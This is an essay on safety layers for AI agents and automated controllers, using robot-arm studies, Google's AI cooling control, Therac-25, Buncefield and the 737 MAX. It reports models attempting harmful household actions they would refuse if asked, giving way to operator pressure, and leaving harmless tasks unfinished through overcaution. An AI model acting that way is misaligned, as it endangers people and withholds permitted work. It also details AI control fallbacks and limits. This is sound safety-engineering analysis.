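Models might do better if the software prompted them to consider safety as a separate question. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave Astra control of a cheap robot arm and three household instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. Astra attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in 4. Harm came up in only 3 of its 464 calls. The caution it expressed was nearly always about the robot's own movement, such as not dragging the blade.

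Grover then showed Astra the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. Astra declined all 15 times and agreed to all 15 harmless versions. The control software had never prompted Astra to make this decision. Astra could stop early only with a command for goals that "cannot be achieved", which it used only when it had trouble with the manipulation.

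The check requires one extra call to the model, but the evidence for it is limited. With 15 trials, the true rates of missed hazards and needless refusals could each be as high as 20%. Grover tested the check on recorded images, not during live control. The instructions also named the place where a child or pet would encounter the object, which made the hazard easier to recognise than that of a mirror that burns at 20 milliwatts.

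Asking first would probably not have solved the laser problem, because Claude's plans were sensible before it acted. A better way to set numerical limits would be to let the model draft them, have someone who knows the equipment check them, and then enforce them in the driver.

The model also has to stand by its own check when an operator is impatient. In SayDo, the operator responded to refusals with a scripted reassurance, then a claim of authority, then a repeat of the request, none of which added information about the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes in which it controlled the robot step by step, but gave way to this pressure in 54 more. Most models that gave way did so at the first reassurance. A driver could enforce Alt's suggestions that an override should have to acknowledge the specific hazard and that there should be rules about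 who can give one.

The two GPT models never gave in, but they were also the most cautious when there was no hazard. Astra left 28% of harmless tasks unfinished when controlling the robot step by step, partly because of faults in the simulation. If each unfinished task costs $50 of a technician's time, the average is about $14 per harmless task. If each task has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrecking a $200,000 instrument, a check that stops 90% of dangerous actions would save about $180 per task. The same check would save 45 cents per task if the equipment at risk were a $500 hotplate.

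At Astra's refusal rate in RoboHarm, two in 100 trials, the check would instead save only about $4 per task on the expensive instrument. A laboratory could get a better idea of which figure applies to its own set-up by disconnecting the equipment's power and giving the agent instructions it should refuse.

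## Google's AI control of cooling plant

Unlike most laboratory experiments, cooling in a data centre can't wait when a check stops the agent in control, because the servers keep producing heat. Google therefore kept the conventional controller ready to take over when it let an AI system control its cooling plant.

The AI is a group of neural networks that predict how the plant's settings will affect its energy use. It is not a language model. From 2016, Google and DeepMind, its AI research company, used such a system to recommend settings, which the data centre operators reviewed and applied themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this too laborious and asked for similar energy savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres.

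A later system, BCOOLER, is better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two tests of it that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. One was on a university campus and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system's core algorithm was similar to the one in Google's data centres. BCOOLER controlled the chiller plant, which makes cold water for cooling the air, by adjusting 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps.

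### One control cycle

Both systems choose new settings every five minutes. In BCOOLER, a cycle works like this:

1. BCOOLER reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. (The data-centre system reads thousands of sensors.)
2. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, leaving out any that break a limit on the settings themselves.
3. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the energy use and how high or low each restricted measurement will go in the next 15 minutes.
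4. BCOOLER discards the combinations that seem likely to break a limit on those measurements.
5. It usually picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the ten networks. In 5% of cycles it tries a promising but less certain one, to gather data.
6. The building's own control system checks the chosen settings and can change them before it passes them to the equipment.

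Suppose the water has to stay at or below 7 °C. In step 4, BCOOLER adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average. If the average is 6.8 °C and the standard deviation is 0.1 °C, the total is 6.9 °C and BCOOLER keeps the combination. If the standard deviation is 0.5 °C, the total is 7.3 °C and BCOOLER discards the combination. A less certain prediction therefore needs a larger margin. The networks can agree and still be wrong, though, because they all learn from the same sensor records.

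### Who set each limit

| Limit | Who set it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's main list of safety constraints | The data-centre operators | The AI system in the cloud |
| Google's local constraints | Not stated | The control system on site |
| Google's narrower operating range | DeepMind and Google | The AI system |
| BCOOLER's 59 limits on settings | DeepMind, Google, Trane and the facility managers | BCOOLER, directly |
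| BCOOLER's 24 limits on measurements | The same group | BCOOLER, by prediction |
| The building's own safety checks | Not stated | The building's control system |

In Google's system, the second, on-site check would catch a bad command caused by a bug in the cloud software or a corrupted message, but not a wrong limit that the same operators had entered in both lists. The maximum on an insulin pump has the same weakness.

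BCOOLER never sends a setting outside its limits, but it can't guarantee that measurements will stay within theirs, because measurements also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

Luo and colleagues list the 12 settings for one site, and each had a stated range. Chiller temperatures, for example, could be set from 40 to 52 °F (4 to 11 °C). But at most 24 of the site's 176 available measurements had limits, so the default for the rest was permissive.

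The facility managers found it difficult to write the limits down because they could recognise a problem when they saw one but had never had to list every problem in advance. Some of the limits they supplied contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted settings. Others prohibited things that the conventional controller was already doing, so the team relaxed them. These mistakes were discovered because they stopped BCOOLER from acting, much as Saltzer and Schroeder would have predicted, but a forgotten limit would not have been exposed in this way.

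The team also used fixed rules, rather than the neural networks, to set how many chillers to run. Chillers wear out if they switch on and off too often, so one limit allowed this at most once every two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so their predictions could not show whether a chiller would be needed again in an hour.

### Savings given up for a safety margin

Google deliberately kept its AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduced the energy savings, but don't say by how much. They say Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% from the earlier recommendations and about 30% under direct control, but the two figures may cover different plants and periods.

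BCOOLER's records show that a limit can reduce energy savings. At times BCOOLER tried to make the supply water as warm as possible, up to the limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), presumably because chilling water less takes less power. A higher limit would have saved more energy but left less spare cooling if demand suddenly rose.

The same episode shows the risk of basing a limit on one sensor. The temperature sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, which BCOOLER used for the limit. BCOOLER therefore set the chiller to 47 °F, and the main sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the main sensor was right. If that sensor read 2 °F too low, the water was actually at 47 °F, and neither the limit nor any other check that used the same sensor would have caught the error.

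### Returning to the conventional controller

At Luo and colleagues' two sites, the conventional controller was the default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant ignored them until an operator turned on a switch. The plant automatically returned to the conventional controller if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no settings because of a bug or conflicting limits. Either side could also turn BCOOLER off by hand, and Trane then had to turn the switch on again before BCOOLER could resume.

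Similarly, the cooling plant in Google's data centres went to a neutral state if the AI broke a safety constraint, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also return to the conventional rules at any time. Gamble and Gao list "constant communication" between the cloud and the plant as a safety mechanism, but they don't explain what happens if the connection fails. The sensible design would be a watchdog that returns control to the conventional controller after one or two missed messages. This should work because that controller is on site and doesn't need the cloud.

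Falling back to the conventional controller costs only the AI's extra savings, because the plant keeps cooling. Suppose those savings are $1,000 a day. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 71% of operators that had suffered a significant outage put the cost of their worst one at $100,000 or more. If an outage costs $100,000, a day on the conventional controller is worthwhile when the chance that the AI would cause an outage that day is above about 1% (1,000 / 101,000). Most outages have other causes, but an operator with a specific reason to distrust the AI could easily put the chance that high.

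### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this kind of arrangement a Simplex architecture. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has been able to verify fully, a simple controller that people trust, and a switch between them. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 article, and his doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

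Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the switch should reject any command that might make the system unstable and accept every other command, without needing to judge whether it is a good one. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the much older design for the 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

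*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "recoverable" if the trusted controller can keep the system within its limits from that point on. The switch has to act while the state is still recoverable, which means before the system reaches the limit.

Suppose a server room warms by 0.5 °C a minute when it loses cooling, and its maximum is 27 °C. The conventional controller needs 4 minutes to take effect, and the room warms by 2 °C in that time. The switch must therefore act at or below

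27 − (0.5 × 4) = 25 °C.

This assumes that the switch checks the temperature continuously. If it checks every five minutes, it could find 24.9 °C at one check and 27.4 °C at the next, which is already too hot. The delay between checks has to be part of the calculation, so the switch must act at 27 − 0.5 × (4 + 5) = 22.5 °C. The same sum for other cases gives these switching temperatures:

| Warming without cooling | Continuous checks | A check every minute | A check every five minutes |
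|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C a minute | 25 °C | 24.5 °C | 22.5 °C |
| 1 °C a minute | 23 °C | 22 °C | 18 °C |
| 2 °C a minute | 19 °C | 17 °C | 9 °C |

If the room normally runs at 22 °C and the table gives 18 °C or 9 °C, the AI could never have control. The operator would need more frequent checks or a faster fallback. If the sensor might read 1 °C too low, every figure in the table would be another degree lower.

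Google's system and BCOOLER both switch after the AI has broken a constraint, whereas a Simplex switch acts earlier. Switching afterwards is safe only if the constraint includes a safety margin. In the example, if the room's real maximum is 27 °C, continuous checks would protect it with a constraint of 25 °C but not with one of 27 °C.

The trusted controller also has to be working when the switch hands control to it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the trusted controller or the switch, that protection is lost. Google reduced this risk by running the AI in the cloud and the fallback controller on site, although the two may still share sensors.

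If the AI regains control as soon as the temperature drops below 25 °C, it may repeat the same mistake, and the plant could alternate between the two controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a switch that returns control only after the system has stabilised under the trusted controller. An operator who has to turn BCOOLER back on by hand can also wait for the plant to stabilise, and can find out what went wrong before doing so.

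### Savings and constraint violations

| Source | Where | Length | Energy savings | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | Several Google data centres | Nine months | 12% at launch, rising to about 30% | No figure |
| Luo and colleagues | University campus | Three months | 9% | Constraints met "most of the time" |
| Luo and colleagues | Mixed-use building | Three months | 13% | Constraints met "most of the time" |

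The figures are Google's own account of its product. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the earlier 40% claim because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it.

Luo and colleagues made a better comparison by running BCOOLER and the conventional controller on alternate days and comparing hours with similar weather and demand. Trane had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the energy savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. BCOOLER broke constraints about as often as the conventional controller did, but the text gives no rate for either. The researchers excluded the two hours after each change of controller, which makes the energy comparison fairer but leaves out data on how smoothly the switch worked.

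BCOOLER saved the most energy when the weather was cool and demand was low, and less when the equipment was running near its maximum. An operator could therefore use the conventional controller on the hottest days, when a mistake would be most serious, and give up relatively little of the energy savings.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zhan (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports savings of 14% to 21% from learned control of air-cooling units in a working data centre. The experiments ran for 2,000 hours in total without violating any safety or operating constraints. That is a better record than BCOOLER's, but it covers less than three months of operation. Even if every hour counted as an independent test, the true rate could still be about 13 violations a year.

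There is much less evidence for language models. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of heating, ventilation and cooling and judged none of the systems ready for use now. Of the 15 studies about control, 12 used only simulations. The main exception was a project in a real office, where a model that takes in text and images chose the settings under human supervision. The project reported energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks, which is too short to cover a full summer and winter.

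Neubauer and colleagues conclude that prompts alone cannot enforce limits on comfort, settings or equipment capacity. They recommend having a language model propose settings and a physics-based model approve them. BCOOLER's filter and the building's own checks already do something similar. Speed is less of a problem, because one language-model system for chillers needed about two seconds per decision, and a chiller plant allows minutes for each one.

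Operators remain cautious about AI control. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, the share who would let a trained AI control equipment settings, such as cooling setpoints within a pre-defined range, fell from 35% to 31% in a year. Only 16% would let it change how mechanical and electrical equipment is configured.

### Why cooling is an easy case

Water and air change temperature slowly enough for a five-minute cycle that software or a person can often correct a bad setting before it does damage. Claude's first step with the laser diode left no time for correction. Cooling can also tolerate small violations, and the conventional controller had run the plant for years before Google added the AI. Switching away from the AI is much less useful in systems that have no simple and harmless fallback.

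The fallback may get worse if nobody uses it. In the BCOOLER trials, the conventional controller ran every other day, so somebody would soon have noticed a fault in it. After a year of uninterrupted AI control, the conventional rules might no longer suit the equipment, and the staff might be out of practice. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises a similar concern about how AI tools affect staff performance. Running the plant conventionally for one day a month would test the fallback and, at BCOOLER's higher savings rate, reduce average energy savings only from 13% to about 12.6%.

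The margin for error in cooling is also shrinking as server racks draw more power. The share of operators with at least one rack drawing 30 kilowatts or more rose from 19% in 2025 to 24% in 2026, according to Donnellan and colleagues. If a room's power doubles and nothing else changes, the room warms about twice as fast without cooling. In the worked example, the switch would then have to act at 23 °C instead of 25 °C, so a limit that was safe before would now be too high.

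## Therac-25 and Buncefield, where one layer was trusted to cover another

When Google gave an AI control of its cooling plant, it kept the conventional controller as a fallback. By contrast, when Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) gave the computer more control in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine released in late 1982, it left out some of the hardware that had protected patients in earlier models. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six people, three of whom died as a result.

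The Buncefield fuel depot in England had a hardware safeguard against overfilling its tanks, but it was not working on 11 December 2005. A tank overflowed and the petrol vapour exploded.

### The interlocks that AECL left out

The Therac-25 treats shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it makes by firing a much stronger electron beam at a target. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam comes on without the target in place, the patient receives a concentrated dose many times too large.

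For *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner reconstructed events from lawsuits and regulators' files because they could not get detailed information about how AECL developed its software. They explain that the earlier Therac-20 was based on a machine that could run without a computer, and that it had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to monitor how the beam moved across the treatment area. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for these jobs and decided not to duplicate all the hardware.

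AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors because the company assumed that testing and field use had reduced them. The analysis put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion, without justification. If that figure was per treatment, the error should happen once in 250 million treatments. The clinic in Tyler, Texas, had treated just over 500 patients when its first overdose occurred.

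| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Editing |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 (clinic) or 25,000 (AECL) | Editing |
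| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Counter |

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The dose estimates are rough, because clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different doses.

### An edit within eight seconds

Leveson and Turner explain the Tyler overdoses from AECL's own description of the fault:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she needed "e" for electrons. This was a common slip, since most treatments used X-rays.
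2. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, the software recorded that data entry was complete and began to set up the machine for X-rays. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds.
3. The operator moved the cursor back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom. The set-up routine looked for edits only during the first part of the eight seconds, so it missed the change.
4. A separate routine read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
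5. The machine now had X-ray settings and an electron turntable. The software apparently had no check that compared the two, and the screen showed "beam ready".

When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The display showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. The beam was too intense for the dose sensors, so they gave a low reading. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 90 to 140 times the intended dose of 180 rads. He died five months after the accident.

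AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. Three weeks after the first overdose, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died in May. The hospital's physicist then worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault, and found that it depended on typing the correction quickly. An AI agent correcting its own entry would probably take much less than eight seconds every time.

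### A counter that returned to zero

A fault in a software interlock caused the second Yakima overdose. Before treatment, the operator could turn the turntable to a position where a light helped align the patient. In that position there was no target in the beam's path, so the software was supposed to check the turntable's position before allowing the beam.

According to Leveson and Turner, the software ran this check only if a variable named Class3 was not zero. While the machine was getting ready, a set-up routine ran several hundred times and added one to Class3 on each pass. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 gave zero. In Python, the logic would look roughly like this:

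```python
class3 = (class3 + 1) % 256
if class3 != 0:
    check_turntable()
```

On every 256th pass, the software skipped the check and treated the turntable as correctly placed. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes. The patient was due to receive 86 rads in total and probably received 8,000 to 10,000.

Zero acted as a permissive default, much like the missing speed limit that let a robot command through. Testing was unlikely to reveal the fault. Even if one press in 256 had caused it, a tester who pressed the button 100 times would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing it.

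AECL corrected this fault by setting Class3 to a fixed non-zero number on each pass, but kept the rule that zero means "safe". A more restrictive design would block the beam until the check had run and passed, so that a skipped check could not be mistaken for a successful one.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

The University of Chicago used a Therac-20 to teach students. Frank Borger, a physicist there, noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. The students made many different typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, Borger experimented and found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses. Leveson and Turner report that he traced the blown fuses to the same software fault as in the Therac-25.

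On the Therac-20, the software error was only a nuisance because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. They had done so since the university acquired the machine, and nobody had realised that the software was at fault.

A working safeguard can therefore hide faults in the layer before it. Suppose a software fault puts a machine in a dangerous state 20 times a year, and a hardware interlock fails to stop it once in 1,000 times. The machine will injure someone about once in 50 years, and the chance of no injuries in ten years is 82%. People who count only injuries will conclude that the software is safe. If an engineer then installs the same software on a machine without the interlock, it will cause about 20 accidents a year.

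Leveson and Turner do not show that AECL relied on the Therac-20's record in particular. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20, so he had no reason to ask whether the older machine's interlocks had been compensating for errors in those routines.

Likewise, a robot driver's clean record on an industrial arm with its own speed cap is weak evidence that it will be safe on a home-made arm without one. A log of how often the cap limited the arm's speed would be more informative.

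Confidence in a safeguard can also keep people from recognizing an accident that has already happened. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machines and claimed that the hazard rate had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff did not believe she had received an overdose. Leveson and Turner report that the clinic's physicist later attributed this disbelief to the additional safety devices the manufacturer had installed. The staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. They recorded the cause as unknown, and 13 months later another patient at the clinic had a similar burn.

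### The switch at Buncefield

Tank 912 at Buncefield could hold six million litres of petrol. A gauge measured the level and was supposed to set off three alarms in turn as the tank filled. Higher up was an independent switch that should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators responsible for major hazards, gives these times:

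| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50, 10 December | Petrol starts to flow into the tank |
| 03:05, 11 December | The gauge sticks |
| 05:37 | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof |
| 06:01 | Somebody presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

At Buncefield, all three alarms depended on the stuck gauge, so none sounded because of a common-cause failure. Supervisors normally waited for the alarms before acting. The screen showed a constant level for two and a half hours. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the rate before a late increase, about 1.4 million litres would have entered the tank in that time.

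More than 250,000 litres escaped. The fire alarm also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days. It might have been much worse on a working day, because a large industrial estate was next door.

The independent switch had failed because of a lever that technicians used to test it. The lever had three positions:

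- horizontal, in which the switch worked normally;
- raised, which simulated a full tank and set off the alarm for a test;
- lowered, which disabled the switch on a tank like this one.

The lever had a lowered position because the same product could also detect low levels, and that use required a different test. Tank 912 did not need this position. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made the padlock's purpose clear. The installer, Motherwell Control Systems, fitted the switch without it, apparently because its staff thought the lock was only meant to prevent tampering. Without the padlock, a technician could leave the lever down after a test, or it could fall by itself.

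The regular tests could not reveal this problem, because raising the lever set off the alarm whether the lever had been horizontal beforehand or had been hanging down for months. If technicians leave the lever down after one test in ten, the switch will be out of service about a tenth of the time, however reliable its parts are. Testing more often would not reduce that share, because each test is another chance to leave the lever down.

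*CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) suggests recording the instruction to replace the padlock together with the reason for it. A technician who knows that the switch won't work without the padlock is more likely to look for a missing one. TAV later added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal, a solution that depended less on anyone's memory.

### Two layers that relied on each other

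The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell. They did not always log the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Nobody established why it kept sticking.

People can tolerate a bad gauge if they think a switch will stop the tank from overflowing. The Competent Authority found that the depot's reliance on the two devices was circular. It depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of service. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauge system was becoming unreliable. In 2004, the tank stayed in use for about three months although people knew its previous switch didn't work.

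A red emergency stop button on the control screen was supposed to close the valves on the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Walls around the tanks were meant to contain a spill, but some of their joints leaked during the fire. Staff had seen leaks before the accident, but nobody had repaired them.

The Therac-20's interlocks worked and hid software faults. At Buncefield the switch was not working, but its presence made a faulty gauge seem less urgent than it was. In both cases, anyone who looked only at the number of accidents would have thought the system was sound.

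### Four conditions for relying on another layer

A designer may want to leave a software limit loose, or leave it out, because another layer will catch the error. The two accidents suggest that this is reasonable only if:

- the other layer exists on this particular machine;
- it covers this particular hazard;
- somebody has tested it as installed and confirmed that it was in service after the test;
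- whenever it acts, somebody records the event and investigates it as a failure of the layer before it.

| Condition | Therac-25 and Therac-20 | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | The Therac-25 lacked interlocks that the Therac-20 had | Nobody had connected the emergency stop button |
| It covers the hazard | The dose sensors gave low readings during a large overdose | The three alarms could not detect a stuck gauge |
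| Somebody has tested it as installed | AECL could not reproduce the switch fault that it claimed to have fixed | A test could leave the independent switch disabled |
| Somebody investigates each event | Fuses blew in Chicago for years before anyone found the cause | Supervisors freed the gauge without always logging the fault |

Suppose a laboratory plans to let an agent set any temperature because it assumes the heater has a thermal cutout. Someone first has to confirm that this model has one. A cutout that trips at 240 °C may prevent a fire, but it won't protect a sample that is ruined at 60 °C, so the laboratory would still need a software limit for the sample.

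The best test is to heat an empty vessel until the cutout trips, because this checks the sensor, the wiring and the power switch together. A test button may check only part of the circuit, as the lever at Buncefield did. Realistic tests are not always practical. Filling a petrol tank to the brim to see whether the pump stops risks a spill, and a thermal fuse cannot be reused once it melts. In those cases, a second person can check the device's position and wiring after the test.

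Even a few trips can be strong evidence that the software limit isn't working. If it works as expected, perhaps one dangerous command a year gets past it and trips the cutout. Three trips in one month would then happen by chance only about once in 11,000 months. A much better explanation is that the software limit is wrong, missing or switched off. A technician who only resets the cutout each time misses this evidence.

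The agent should not be able to reset the cutout and continue. The operator at Tyler could resume treatment after a malfunction by pressing "P". In November 1985, Canadian regulators had asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after such malfunctions, which would have removed the option to continue with one key. AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three, according to Leveson and Turner. Four months later at Tyler, one retry gave the first patient another overdose.

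It should also be clear who has to check these conditions. At Buncefield, the supplier, the installer and the operator each relied on somebody else to understand the switch. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The depot's operator could hire contractors, but it remained legally responsible for preventing a major accident. A laboratory that buys a heater, downloads a driver and rents a model could have the same problem if each supplier assumes that another has set the limit.

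We can't tell from two accidents how often people rely on another layer without trouble, because regulators do not investigate the depots where the switch worked. But checking the four conditions for one heater might take an afternoon, which is worthwhile if the alternative is to trust a device that nobody has looked at.

### The case against a second limit

An engineer could object that duplicate limits complicate a system and cause more needless stops, and the accidents give this argument some support. The counter that caused the Yakima overdose was part of a safety check. The Buncefield switch had a dangerous position only because it was designed to serve another purpose as well, and the pump that probably ignited the vapour was there to fight fires.

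Needless stops also make people less careful. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 commands a year, of which ten are dangerous. A limit that catches all ten but also stops 1% of the harmless commands produces about 110 stops, so about one stop in 11 blocks a dangerous command. If a second limit needlessly stops a different 1%, the share falls to about one in 21. The operator at Tyler had learned from experience that a stop meant inconvenience, and she treated this one the same way.

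The Vancouver clinic added an interlock to its own Therac-25, which AECL called "redundant". The other users disagreed. The interlock checked the current in the part of the machine that produces the electrons, and it isn't clear whether it would have prevented any of the six overdoses. But AECL had not yet found all the faults in its software, so it had little basis for calling any extra protection unnecessary.

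Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep the standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, though they don't argue for duplicating everything. They also advise treating the software as a single component whose failure alone must not be enough to cause a disaster. On that view, two checks in the same program count as one layer. A simple hardware device is more useful as a second layer because it can fail in fewer ways, so its failures are easier to protect against.

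"An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" also questions numerical estimates of safety. It suggests that AECL may have calculated its claimed 100,000-fold improvement in safety by combining the failure probability of a small switch with those of the other interlocks. Such a calculation leaves out software errors, which are hard to quantify and may matter more than everything it includes. The same caution applies to any estimate that multiplies the failure rates of two layers, even one that allows for shared failures.

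Leveson and Turner conclude from the Therac-20 that reused software is not necessarily safer, although engineers often assume that heavy use has made it so. They write that "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". They think that rewriting the software with a simple design may be safer in many cases. But new code will also have faults, and they expect that "there will always be another bug", so the hardware safeguard is needed with both old and new code.

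In its eventual corrections, AECL deliberately duplicated one limit. The original software shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. AECL changed the software to shut off the beam after one high pulse and added a circuit that did the same independently. Only administrative staff could reset the circuit. AECL also installed a sensor that measured the turntable's position independently of the computer. A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

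Many designers have not followed this advice. Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* (2017) that software still often replaces hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft and other dangerous systems, and often controls the backups that remain. A heater's cutout has the same weakness if the agent's computer can switch it off.

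## The Boeing 737 MAX and limits on repeated actions

Pilots were supposed to catch a software error on the Boeing 737 MAX. The flight software limited each movement but not the total, and two of these airliners crashed after it repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

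### What MCAS does

An airliner has a small wing at the tail called the horizontal stabilizer. On the 737, a motor tilts the whole stabilizer to set the aircraft's balance, or trim. The pilots' control column moves the elevators, which are smaller hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer. Pilots pull or push the column to raise or lower the nose, then adjust the trim so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing. If the stabilizer tilts too far, the elevators can no longer counteract it.

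A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which air meets it (the angle of attack) becomes too steep. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they sit higher and further forward. The US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), explains that close to a stall these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the stabilizer to push the nose down, so that the pilot has to pull harder. MCAS operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and an airliner rarely gets into the conditions it is meant for.

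A vane on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, describes how the two flight computers alternated running MCAS from one flight to the next, each using only the vane on its own side.

When Boeing first assessed the hazards in 2012, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6° per activation. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° at low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. At high speeds, where the same movement has more effect, the limit was 0.65°.

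### How the movements added up

From its neutral position, the stabilizer can tilt 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Two activations of 2.5° add up to 5°, which is more than that. On the Lion Air flight, the trim was usually above 5 on the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down. From 5, two uncorrected activations reach the end exactly:

5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 0.

With the original limit of 0.6°, it would have taken nine.

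MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27° a second, so a full activation took about nine seconds. It then needed a reset before it could act again. If a pilot pressed the trim switches on the control wheel, even briefly, MCAS stopped and reset. If the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again. According to KNKT, this design was based on the assumption that pilots would always restore the trim completely. If a pilot pressed the switch for only a second, MCAS could move the stabilizer all five degrees within about 25 seconds of the start of the first activation.

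Even careful corrections might not keep the stabilizer from reaching its stop. If a pilot restored 2.3° after each activation of 2.5°, the stabilizer would end up 0.2° closer to the stop each time and reach it on the 14th activation.

The Lion Air flight recorder shows at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots. For most of the flight, they brought the trim back above 5 units. In the last minute, their corrections became shorter than the automatic movements, and the trim fell almost to zero. If each of the 26 commands had moved the stabilizer 2.5°, the total would have been 65°, nearly four times the stabilizer's range.

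### Three limits on a repeated command

A command that a system can repeat needs a limit on each action, a limit on the total over a period, and a limit on the resulting state. MCAS had only the limit on each action.

Suppose a laboratory agent adds acid to a flask to bring the pH down to 7, but the pH probe is stuck at 9. The agent sees no change, so it adds another dose every minute. More than 5 ml at once could make the liquid spatter, more than 20 ml an hour could overheat it, and the sample can take at most 60 ml in total.

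| Limits in force | Most acid at once | Most in an hour | Most in an eight-hour night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ml per dose | 5 ml | 300 ml | 2,400 ml |
| 20 ml an hour | 20 ml | 20 ml | 160 ml |
| 60 ml in the flask | 60 ml | 60 ml | 60 ml |
| All three | 5 ml | 20 ml | 60 ml |

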